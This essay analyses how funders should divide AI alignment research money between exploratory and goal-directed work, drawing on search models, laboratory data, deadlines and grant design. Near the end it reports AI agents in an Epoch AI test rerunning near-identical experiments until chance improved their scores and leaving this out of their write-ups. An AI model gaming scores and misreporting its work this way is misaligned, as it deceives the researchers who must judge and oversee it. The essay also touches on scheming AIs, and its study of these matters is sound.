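*z* = −*c* + *β* × (average of the larger of *x* and *z*)

Here *β* is at most 1 and gets smaller as the delay gets longer. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once she finds a reward larger than the reservation price of every box still closed.

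In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either of two technologies. The interest rate is 10% per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | One period | Two periods |
| Saving | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing |
| Value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

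The company should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, safer and worth nearly three times as much. If omega succeeds, the search ends, and if it fails, the company can still turn to alpha. A project's place in the order depends on its chance of producing a result good enough to make the other projects unnecessary, not on how badly it can fail.

This result supports funding risky research first, but it is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9, a difference of less than 1%. If the interest rate rises from 10% to 11%, the company should develop alpha and never start omega. It should also choose alpha if it can afford only one of them.

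The rule doesn't favour risk for its own sake either. If several methods would solve the same problem equally well, and delay doesn't matter, Pandora should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. A method that costs 8 and has a 40% chance of success would tie with one that costs 1 and has a 5% chance. An exploratory line should come first if it is cheap enough, or if its success would be worth much more than that of the alternatives.

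Weitzman points out in a footnote that *β* can also stand for the chance of opening a box without causing a catastrophic accident, which would end the search and wipe out the rewards. In the example, a 9% chance of such an accident would lower a project's reservation price as much as one more period of delay. A funder could apply the same reasoning to research that might speed up dangerous AI, although nobody knows what probability to use.

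### Paying as the research goes

Pandora pays the full price of a box before she sees anything inside it. Weitzman listed this as one of the model's limitations, because a real funder can stop partway through a project. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models that case. The funder repeatedly reviews a single project using the latest information, and pays for each step knowing that it will be able to review the next.

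The rule for whether to pay for the next step depends on the current estimate of the project's benefit, how uncertain that estimate is, and how much the funder would still have to spend. Money already spent doesn't affect the decision. The main consequence is that it can be right to start a project that would lose money on average if the funder had to finish it.

In the two-stage example, if stage one is reliable, a funder who must commit to both stages needs at least a 10% chance that the line of research is promising. A funder who can stop after stage one needs only about 2% to fund that stage, but then needs 8% to fund stage two. A line with a 6% chance would lose 2 on average under a full commitment and gain 1.8 if the funder can stop. The required chance should be higher for stage two because the payment is larger and there is less left to learn before making it.

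The value of an extra review depends on how reliable the earlier stage was. Suppose the funder splits stage two in half and checks at the midpoint whether the line of research will succeed. If stage one was reliable, the extra check adds only 0.1, because the funder has already dropped nearly all the failures, but it adds 0.6 if 30% of the hopeless lines got through stage one. A funder that reviews everything every quarter is probably using researchers' time on checks that add little.

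### The Gittins index

Pandora opens each box once and collects a single prize at the end. Many research choices are more like deciding each year which of several projects to work on. A year's work on a project may produce something useful, and it also shows what the project is likely to produce later. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds.

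John Gittins showed in the 1970s that one version has an exact solution. The inputs are a discount rate and, for each project, what its results so far imply about its future payoffs. The output is again one number per project, the Gittins index:

index = (expected discounted payoff before stopping) ÷ (expected discounted time before stopping)

This ratio uses the stopping rule that maximizes it. Each year, the funder supports the project with the highest index, then updates that project's index with the new results.

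Suppose an untested line has a 20% chance of producing 1 unit of benefit every year and otherwise produces nothing, and the first year shows which is true. Each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, so working on a good line forever amounts to 10 discounted years. The best stopping rule is to continue if the line works and quit after one year if it doesn't, so the index is

(0.2 × 10) ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.71

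The funder should therefore try this untested line before one that reliably produces 0.7 a year, even though the untested line averages only 0.2 in its first year.

The proof relies on three assumptions that do not hold in alignment research. A project's payoffs must not change while nobody is working on it, results from one project must reveal nothing about the others, and the work must go on forever, with the future discounted at a constant rate. *Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022) describes what happens without these assumptions.

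The payoffs of research lines change because the models change. A method that works on today's models may fail on smarter ones, and one that is useless now may become practical as models improve. A funder should therefore occasionally reconsider lines it has dropped. When payoffs change in this way, no index for ranking research lines is optimal in general.

Results from one alignment project also bear on others. When Betley's team found emergent misalignment, the result changed the prospects of several safeguards at once. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should open a box earlier if its contents reveal something about the others, but he found no simple rule.

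A deadline works in the opposite direction, because there is less time to use a discovery. The index of the untested line falls steadily as time runs out:

| Years left | Index of the untested line |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

With five years left, the untested line beats a safe line that produces 0.4 a year. With two years left, it loses.

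Olszewski and Weber point out in *A More General Pandora Rule?* that Weitzman's rule also does not cover cases where the payoff depends on everything the searcher finds and not just the best of it. A developer who wants several safeguards to work together faces this situation. Because so many assumptions fail and some of the corrections have opposite effects, a funder shouldn't trust the exact number that any of these formulas produces. It can still use them to see which facts would change its decision, such as a higher cost or a nearer deadline.

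### Nearly a million trials on proteins

Zhuo studied a rare case in which the records are detailed enough to test such ideas on actual laboratories. Between 2000 and 2015, the NIH spent $1.3 billion on the Protein Structure Initiative, whose laboratories worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The public records cover 961,260 experimental trials on 335,553 proteins. About 98% of the trials failed, and only the first success on each protein counted. Every day, the laboratories had to choose between proteins that looked likely to work and proteins they knew little about. They gave 71% of the proteins a single trial.

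Zhuo tried to infer from these daily choices what rule the four largest laboratories were following. The rule that fitted best gives every possible trial a score:

score = expected reward + √(*a* ÷ *j*) − *b* × (time since the protein's last trial)

Here *j* is 1 for a protein's first trial, 2 for its second and so on, and *a* and *b* are numbers estimated from the data. The square root is an exploration bonus, half as large for the fourth trial as for the first. The laboratories behaved much as if they used this formula, though they did not.

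Zhuo then simulated what would have happened from 2005 onwards without the bonus, with each laboratory always choosing the trials that looked best at the time. In the simulation, the four laboratories together tried 82% fewer proteins, published 51% fewer new structures and received 57% fewer citations. In the laboratory that Zhuo describes in most detail, output without exploration was just as high in the first year but fell afterwards as the known good prospects ran out.

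A later version of the study, *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025), gives a more mixed picture. It infers each laboratory's priorities from its choices, uses them to measure total reward, and compares several rules with the one that fitted the laboratory's behaviour.

| Laboratory | Always choose the best-looking trial | Try every protein once, then choose the best-looking trial |
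|---|---|---|
| California | +25% | +28% |
| Illinois | −71% | −43% |
| New Jersey | −65% | −46% |

The fourth laboratory, in New York, resembles those in Illinois and New Jersey, but its records have missing or misordered dates for more than half of the successful trials. Zhuo writes that rules without exploration did worse than rules with it at every laboratory, but in California even the rule with no exploration would have beaten what the laboratory actually did. The California laboratory seems to have spread its effort badly, and Zhuo can't explain why it differs from the others.

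The simulations also suggest why exploration helped elsewhere. If the laboratories had known every trial's true chance of success, choosing the best trials would have roughly doubled their rewards or more. But in Illinois, large errors in the predictions cut that rule's reward by about 60%, while the exploring rule lost only about 5%. Exploration helped mostly by protecting against wrong predictions about which proteins were promising, and alignment funders have far less data with which to make such predictions.

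The percentages are a poor guide to alignment for several reasons. The simulated successes and failures come from a statistical model that Zhuo trained on the real trials, so the results depend on that model's accuracy. The laboratories ran dozens of short, similar trials a day and could see clearly whether each had worked. They never formally abandoned a protein, so the study measures the value of trying many things but provides little evidence about the value of stopping. "Exploration" here means trying an untested protein in pursuit of a fixed goal, so all of these trials were goal-directed work.

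### AI agents with a limited budget

AI agents are easier to experiment on than laboratories, because a researcher can give several agents the same task and change only the rule for dividing effort. Yu, Bai and colleagues did this in *PRIMESCIENTIST* (September 2026). In their system, one agent writes research plans and another carries them out, and they share a budget of 1.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The system keeps the plans in a tree, in which each branch develops one idea.

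The system chooses among tested branches at random, but favours those that have scored well. The chance of choosing a branch is proportional to its average score raised to the power *α*, where

*α* = 1 ÷ (share of the budget left), up to a maximum of 10

If two branches have average scores of 0.6 and 0.3, the system chooses the better one 67% of the time when the whole budget is left, 80% when half is left, and 99.9% when a tenth is left. It explores early and concentrates on the better branch later, as the falling index in the deadline example suggests it should.

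Yu and colleagues first compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a simpler system that keeps refining its current best attempt. On 12 tasks in which the agents had to rediscover known findings about AI, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 and AutoResearch 0.702, and PrimeScientist made about half as many attempts. Most of the gap comes from one task, without which the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of adapting to the budget, because the two systems plan their research differently.

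A narrower test held everything constant except the rule for choosing branches. On eight tasks, the adaptive rule averaged 0.598, always choosing the best branch averaged 0.563, and choosing at random averaged 0.546. Each rule had one run per task. Yu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on six tasks with a smaller model and two or three runs per rule:

| Rule for choosing branches | Average score on six tasks |
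|---|---|
| Adapts to the remaining budget | 0.537 |
| Always favours the best branches strongly (*α* = 10) | 0.507 |
| Random (*α* = 0) | 0.502 |
| Always favours the best branches moderately (*α* = 3) | 0.452 |

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the adaptive rule won because it struck a better balance, the moderate rule should have done reasonably well, but it came last. The result also depends on a single task, speeding up a program that stores data. Without that task, the adaptive and random rules both average 0.528. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the ranking.

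The results for small budgets may be more useful to a funder. Yu and colleagues gave PrimeScientist and AutoResearch between 250,000 and 1 million tokens on three tasks. At the two lowest budgets, PrimeScientist never did better than AutoResearch and usually did worse. Planning took 38% of the tokens in one breakdown. A small funder could easily spend too much of its budget in the same way, on reviews and strategy papers about how to divide it.

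Like Zhuo's study, the experiment doesn't measure the value of stopping. PrimeScientist drops a plan when it scores well below the branch it came from, but every rule in the narrower tests used the same cut-off. The agents also got a score after each attempt, which alignment researchers usually don't get.

### When exploration has no option value

Exploratory work that is cheap to start and could lead anywhere can still have no option value, because the freedom to stop is worth nothing if no result would change a later decision. Suppose stage two costs 3 instead of 4 in the two-stage example in which half the promising lines show nothing in time. A line that has shown nothing would still bring in 3.7 on average, so the funder should continue whatever it sees. The project is then worth 1 whether or not the funder can stop it.

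A funder who starts with the safest project may get a result that doesn't help decide what to fund next. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a searcher with a safe box and a risky one. If she opens the safe box first, she should open the risky one next whatever she finds, so the first result doesn't affect her decision. She learns more about what to do next by opening the risky box first.

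Research may change decisions made by people other than its funder. The discovery of emergent misalignment influenced how Anthropic trains Claude, and a funder that asked only whether to renew the discoverers' grant would have missed this effect. Private work, like much of MIRI's after 2018, can change only the decisions of the people who see it.

Option value also disappears if nobody ever stops. In the original example, a funder who always pays for stage two gets 0 instead of 3.6, and one who stops only half of the hopeless lines gets 1.8. Researchers who judge their own project have reason to ask for a few more months, especially if their jobs depend on it. A grant that tolerates early failure helps, because they can admit that a line is hopeless without losing their funding.

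Stopping can be expensive too. If ending a hopeless project costs 1, in severance pay or lost skills, the value in the example falls from 3.6 to 2.7, and if it costs 4, the value falls to zero. A disbanded team may also be impossible to reassemble if its idea later looks better. An organisation with several lines of research can avoid much of this cost by moving people between them, which is an argument for funding some exploration inside larger groups.

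Goal-directed work can have as much option value as exploratory work. If the Alignment Research Center's approach is going to fail, for example, the centre may well find out within a year. If it and its funders would then change course, the first year is worth more than one would expect from Christiano's low odds of full success. By contrast, the announced conditions on part of Resolution's grant don't tie the money to what the research finds, though that part does give Coefficient Giving some freedom to expand.

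To justify an exploratory project by its option value, a funder should be able to describe, before the project starts, one result that would make them stop funding it and another that would make them spend more. They should also name who will decide and when. If they can't do this, the project may still deserve money for what it is likely to discover, but it then has to be worth its full cost.

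## Deadlines and handing unfinished research to AI systems

A project that deserves to continue can still be of little use if AI systems become able to cause a catastrophe before the safeguard it is developing is ready. This deadline seems to count against exploratory work in particular, because much of it takes years to become useful. How much it matters depends on when it comes and on whether AI systems can do the later part of the research.

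### How a deadline discounts slow research

Suppose the chance of reaching the deadline is the same every year, about 16%, which makes it 50% likely to come within four years. A line of research that takes *t* years then finishes in time with probability

2^(−*t*/4)

A two-year line of research has a 71% chance of finishing before the deadline, and an eight-year line has a 25% chance. If they cost the same and are otherwise equally likely to succeed, the slower line must be worth 2.8 times as much to justify funding it instead. This ratio depends only on the six years between the two finishing dates, so it would stay the same if developers needed an extra year to adopt either result.

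Suppose that after two years, AI systems make the remaining work four times faster. The slow line's last six years of work then take 1.5 years, so it finishes after 3.5 years in total. Its chance of finishing in time rises to 55%, so it needs to be worth only 1.3 times as much as the fast line.

| Assumption | Two-year line in time | Eight-year line in time | Slow line must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
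| Median deadline of four years | 71% | 25% | 2.8 times as much |
| The same median, but much less certainty about it | 68% | 31% | 2.2 times |
| Median deadline of twelve years | 89% | 63% | 1.4 times |
| Median of four years, AI speeds up all the remaining work | 71% | 55% | 1.3 times |
| Median of four years, AI speeds up half the remaining work | 71% | 37% | 1.9 times |

The last row matters because faster workers don't remove some research delays, such as waiting for a new kind of model to exist. Even if AI systems did their half of the work instantly, the slow line of research would still have to be worth 1.7 times as much.

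In the second row, the funder thinks the median is equally likely to be two years or about 9.6 years. The overall median is still four years, but slow research does better because most of its chance of success comes from cases where the deadline is late. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, thinks everyone should be at least this uncertain. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, Ord defines the deadline as the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the speed of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, gives a 10% chance that AI matching top experts is more than 25 years away, though his median is 2030.

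Ord once decided against writing another book because he thought it would come out too late. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he now puts the chance of missing the deadline at one in five, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the deadline. That is plausible if the best option is often several times better than the next one, though it would remain the best less often if the median deadline were four years away.

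### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that most research on specific risks should wait, mainly because of what he calls nearsightedness. People who work on a distant threat may choose the wrong threat or the wrong approach, or do something that better tools would later make easy. He thought specific research done at the time could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But work that changes a field's direction, improves people's skills or brings in more people is worth more if done early, perhaps ten times as much when it brings in more people.

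Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The case for waiting is much weaker now, because the deadline is closer and researchers can experiment on models that may resemble the dangerous ones. His categories are still useful for sorting exploratory work. Learning which problems are real, as Betley's team did with emergent misalignment, can redirect a field, so it should come early. An open-ended study of one model's quirks is more exposed to nearsightedness, since the next model may not share them.

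He also gave serial depth as a reason to start some research early. Some results need a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, and adding people doesn't shorten the series much. He was least sure of this factor, and the business examples he knew of covered only a couple of years. Serial depth also limits what AI can contribute. A thousand AI agents working in parallel could test a thousand safeguards at once, but they would speed up a long chain of reasoning only if they could do each step faster.

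Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about the deadline favours more direct research now. Many people will have a chance to work on AI that arrives late, but only those working today can prepare for AI that arrives soon. He compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, so an extra unit of work is worth less the more work there will be. The value of preparing for early AI, relative to late AI, is then a product of three ratios. Using median guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he got

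0.22 (how likely) × 1.5 (how relevant today's work will be) × 10 (how much less work there will be) ≈ 3

Preparing for early AI was therefore about three times as valuable as preparing for late AI, even though his colleagues thought early AI much less likely. In a second model, where work done today also attracts more work later, preparing for late AI was about 1.5 times as valuable. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them.

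The guesses behind these results varied widely. Combining the lowest guesses for the three ratios gives about 0.1, and combining the highest gives about 150. The argument about neglect is sound without these numbers, but it applies only while few people are preparing for early AI. Ord believes this is still true of governments. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety now focus too much on early AI and neglect projects that need five years or more.

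### Researchers and funders may need different horizons

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much difference someone could make if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. People who favour concentrating on the earliest date usually say that it is neglected and that the risk of an AI takeover would be highest then. But with more time, the field could attract more money and people and understand the problem better.

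Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the value of that future by multiplying the chances of avoiding other failures, such as a few people seizing power or society locking in bad values. Mia put the value of the future after a 2035 transition at about 1.3 times its value after a 2027 transition and 1.9 times its value after a 2045 one. Will's figures were about 1.5 and 1.6. By these estimates, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do more good in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points.

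Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably meet that condition, but funders probably don't, because turning large sums into new organisations and trained people takes years. It concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away, nearer 2 for researchers and nearer 10 for funders.

The contributors admit that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. The contrast between researchers and funders depends less on these guesses. An eight-year exploratory programme could be a poor use of a senior researcher's time but a good use of a funder's money, yet the funder has to spend that money on somebody's time. It can avoid this conflict by paying people who couldn't contribute much to urgent projects anyway, such as doctoral students or mathematicians new to the field, rather than hiring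 senior staff away from those projects.

### Nesov's case for unfinished research

If AI systems will soon do research, it may be worth starting work that people could not finish themselves. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that people can use even a very incomplete research agenda to direct AI systems later. Without an agenda, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Nesov therefore thinks it makes sense to keep advancing subjects such as the theory of agency, which might take people decades to make practical, even for someone who thinks long timelines are unlikely.

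On this view, a team with a few years left should produce something that others can continue, such as a clear statement of the problem, a record of what failed and a way to recognise an answer. The Alignment Research Center's puzzle about tampered cameras would be good to hand over. MIRI's private notes from after 2018 would be useless unless somebody released them.

A commenter on Nesov's post accepted that future AI systems would probably get some use out of unfinished theory, but thought short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. Working on theory leaves less time for work on existing models or policy. A flawed agenda could also lead AI systems to entrench bad ideas. And theorists have an obvious motive to believe an argument for continuing their own work.

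The tenfold figure is a guess, and the deadline alone doesn't account for it when the research takes eight years. Without any help from AI, the chance of finishing such research in time would fall to one in ten only if the median deadline were about 2.4 years. But the research Nesov has in mind may be much slower. With a four-year median, research that takes twenty years has a 3% chance of finishing in time, and AI that made the work four times faster from year two would raise this to 32%. The slowest research has the most to gain from a handover, so the value of that research depends almost entirely on whether AI systems will be able to do the work.

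It also depends on who controls those systems. Another commenter said that AI companies' agents would pursue only the research that the companies' leaders respect, so theorists should work on their credibility. Someone else replied that outsiders can use the public models. That works only if companies keep selling access to their best models, and they might stop if the models became too dangerous or more profitable to keep. If progress also sped up, public models that lagged 90 days behind the companies' own could be much less capable. A funder who supports research in the hope of handing it to AI systems should therefore set aside money for computing power and try to arrange early access to models. Access matters less for pure theory, which may not need much computing power.

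The harshest reply was that an AI system capable enough to do alignment research would itself be misaligned, so nobody should trust its work. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* offers a partial answer. People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, and they can divide much of alignment research into short tasks, such as running an experiment or checking code for flaws. An AI that cares only about its score on the current task could then move a long project forward without having a long-term goal of its own. Carlsmith accepts that this fails when people can't tell plans that work from plans that only look good.

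### What AI agents could do in 2026

Checking is easiest in mathematics, where AI has been most successful. AI now proves major theorems, and a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that he was impressed when AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, partly because the proof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. But he said proving things is only part of mathematics. Nobody could ask how much information a noisy channel can carry until Claude Shannon invented information theory, and AI had not shown that it could create a theory of that kind. Ord didn't claim that it never would. AI has since proved harder theorems, but it has still mostly answered questions that people had asked.

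AI agents also do well at alignment problems that have a reliable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten known failures, such as flattery and deception, in small models. They collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the ten. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of work. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

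Chen and colleagues then ran a test that bears directly on Nesov's argument. In 30 runs they gave the agents a human idea to start from, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference, so agents may not need people to leave them a direction for problems with a good benchmark. But each idea took a researcher at most eight hours, and all the agents could read the same published literature. An agenda that a team had developed for years in a subject with little literature might help much more.

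*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task that the research group Epoch AI set in October 2026. Two AI agents had to invent a training method that would match a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper on the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if one ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, in effect no improvement. Both agents also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups contained little or no hint of this.

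Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, but they still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score, using a method based on what it remembered of the human one. This gives Nesov's view some support, since the human idea apparently helped, although Astra may have done better simply because it was a stronger model. Fable 5.1 also started with the human method but abandoned it after a few bad results. An agent that abandons a finished idea this easily might also abandon a half-finished one.

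The study closest to exploratory work is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and extra money for experiments. They did all the engineering without help. Their first ideas were close to those of the researchers who wrote the papers, but the agents dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they responded to reviewers' criticism by adding caveats and carrying on. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed both results and rejected them, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

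Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests. The results also agree with those of the company Prime Intellect, whose agents competed to train a small model in as few steps as possible. The newest models did far better than the others, but none found a fundamentally new method.

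All this evidence will become outdated quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the length of task that models can complete half the time is doubling every 3.6 months. Public models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for another two years, the figure would pass 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. But these tasks have checkable answers, so the trend is weak evidence of how soon agents will be able to tell whether an open question is worth pursuing.

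Nobody has yet tested Nesov's claim itself, but Kirgis and colleagues' method could be adapted to do so cheaply. One group of agents would get only the research question, and another would also get a year of the human team's unfinished notes. If the original authors judged the second group's work to be no better, funders would have little reason to pay for research intended for future AI to continue.

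### Which exploratory work people should keep

For now, people's most valuable exploratory work is probably turning vague worries into questions with checkable answers. An AI system may well prove the theorem about debate that Resolution wants, and a computer could check the proof, but neither would show that the theorem's assumptions match how developers train models. The Alignment Research Center still lacks a precise conjecture about models that get good scores for the wrong reasons. Stating one is a job for people, at least until AI systems show they can invent good questions as well as answer them.

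People should also keep looking for problems that no existing test measures. Betley's idle question about a model's values would not have raised any benchmark score, so an agent working to improve a score would have had little reason to ask it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were poor at changing direction even when reviewers told them something was wrong.

Another reason for people to do some research themselves is that they will have to judge what AI systems produce. The misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's test would have fooled a reader who didn't know how to look for repeated runs. Ord pointed out to Wiblin that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task also misses the understanding gained by doing it. If people delegate all the exploratory work, they may lose the ability to recognise bad work just as they start to depend on that ability.

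Work that mostly improves a score on a sound benchmark is a good candidate for handing over to AI systems now, as is large-scale engineering. One commenter on Nesov's post suggested delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until it becomes cheap. Researchers have more reason to start a project immediately if it is slow because nobody knows what to ask. Funders should revisit the division between human and AI work with every new generation of models, because a list of human tasks drawn up in 2026 could be wrong by 2027.

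### Gan's model of early safety knowledge

Waiting for better AI to do the research has a cost of its own, since knowledge can't protect anyone before it exists. The economist Li Gan works this out in a model of a single AI company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, covers the 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The company divides its computing power between making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge *S*, and at every moment

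danger = (danger with no safety knowledge) × e^(−*S*)

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger from then on, so a discovery prevents more harm the earlier it comes. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company spends only 5% of its computing power on safety, and three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the growth in capability. In that scenario, a discovery that halves all later danger lowers the chance of catastrophe to 50% if it comes at the start, to 58% if it comes halfway, and not at all if it comes at the very end.

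Gan concludes that the company should weight its safety research more towards the start than its service to customers. If customers gave up 11.5% of the service they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, and the company weighted the extra safety research towards the start, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate.

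Doing safety research late could still be better if the research became much more productive as models improved, which is a version of Ord's nearsightedness argument. In Gan's model, productivity would have to rise at least 3.2-fold over the 18 months to reverse the conclusion, and even that might not be enough. Ord's tenfold guess is above this minimum, but he was comparing work done decades apart.

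Slowing AI development gives researchers less extra time than one might expect. If the company halved the share of its computing power that it uses to make AI more capable, it would reach the end of the period only about four months later, because its total computing power keeps growing.

The main limitation of Gan's analysis for dividing money between exploratory and goal-directed work is that it treats safety knowledge as a single stock. All safety research adds to it in the same way, and in the main scenario the knowledge never goes out of date. We can use the same figures to estimate roughly what separating the two kinds could change. Suppose an exploratory finding can't be used until halfway through the growth in capability but halves the danger after that, while a goal-directed safeguard halves the danger from the start but stops working halfway, when models become too capable for it.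 The exploratory finding lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, and the safeguard lowers it only to 70%, because most of the danger comes late. If the danger were spread evenly over the growth in capability, each would lower the chance to 65%. If the exploratory finding took longer than the whole 18 months to become usable, the chance would stay at 75%.

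## How grant terms change what researchers attempt

A funder can set aside half its budget for exploratory work and still get very little of it. Researchers choose what to attempt partly based on how long the money lasts, what happens if the first year goes badly, whether they may change direction, and who decides when to stop. A one-year grant for bold, open-ended research will mostly fund low-risk projects if renewal depends on publishing within the year.

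Grant terms also complicate the case for funding research in stages. Researchers who expect the funder to stop hopeless lines of research have a reason to avoid any that might look hopeless after a year.

### Why early failure has to be affordable

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this problem with one funder, one researcher and two periods. In each period the researcher can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method is less likely to work at first, but if it succeeds, it is probably better than the familiar one. The funder sees only whether the researcher succeeded. "Exploration" here means trying the new method, so the model covers risky goal-directed work as well as exploratory work.

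Suppose the familiar method works half the time, while the new one has a 35% chance of working every time and otherwise never works. A researcher who tries the new method first, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, averages 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 successes over two years. A researcher who never tries it averages 1. The funder should therefore want the researcher to try it, but the researcher's own interest depends on the terms:

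| Terms | Average rewards from the familiar method | Average rewards from trying the new one first |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for each success, both years guaranteed | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| A reward for each success, but the grant ends after a first-year failure | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| A reward only for second-year success, both years guaranteed | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Under the second set of terms, the researcher does better with the familiar method. Even under the first set, anyone who finds the new method slightly more work will probably not try it. Rewarding only second-year success gives a much stronger incentive to try the new method, because a researcher who has tried it starts the second year knowing which method to use.

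Someone with two guaranteed years and no reward for results could choose not to work, so Manso's best contract for exploration combines tolerance of early failure with a reward for long-term success. It pays nothing extra for succeeding in the first period. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may pay a bonus for failing, because failure is then better evidence that the researcher tried something new.

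The funder also has to commit in advance. If it offers one short contract at a time, it can reward success in the first period, which encourages the researcher to use the familiar method, or failure, which encourages them to do nothing. In some cases no series of short contracts will persuade the researcher to explore.

Manso finds that the threat of losing a grant discourages shirking but also pushes researchers towards familiar methods, and either effect can be larger. In the model, though, a researcher who tries a new method and fails drops the method and keeps the job. A funder can likewise end a line of research but keep paying the researchers, which preserves much of the benefit of being able to stop unsuccessful work without frightening them into safe projects.

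Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory, where people had to find a good location for a lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended with the best location. The figure was 60% for people on a fixed wage and 40% for people on ordinary performance pay. This supports the theory, but the participants' careers didn't depend on their results.

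### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and they advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. It worked within four years, the NIH renewed the grant, and Capecchi later shared a Nobel Prize. By his own account, the funding would have ended if he had failed to get strong results in time.

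Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity*, then ask whether gentler terms would lead more scientists to take such gambles. They compare NIH grantees with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity that funds biologists on very different terms.

| | Standard NIH grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Three years | Five years |
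| What it pays for | A project with set aims | A person, who may change direction |
| First review | As strict as later ones | Fairly lenient |
| If the funder doesn't renew | The money stops | Two more years of support while the laboratory looks for other funds |

The study compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended mainly on grants from bodies such as the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators, then looked at how much each group's output changed.

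On this measure, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers among the most cited 5% in the life sciences by 55%, and of papers among the top 1% by 97%. The investigators also failed more often, publishing about 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful paper from before the appointment. Their topics changed more too, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

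The two groups published at about the same rate for three years, and the benefit appeared only after four or five. A funder who evaluated the programme after three years would probably have concluded that it had no effect.

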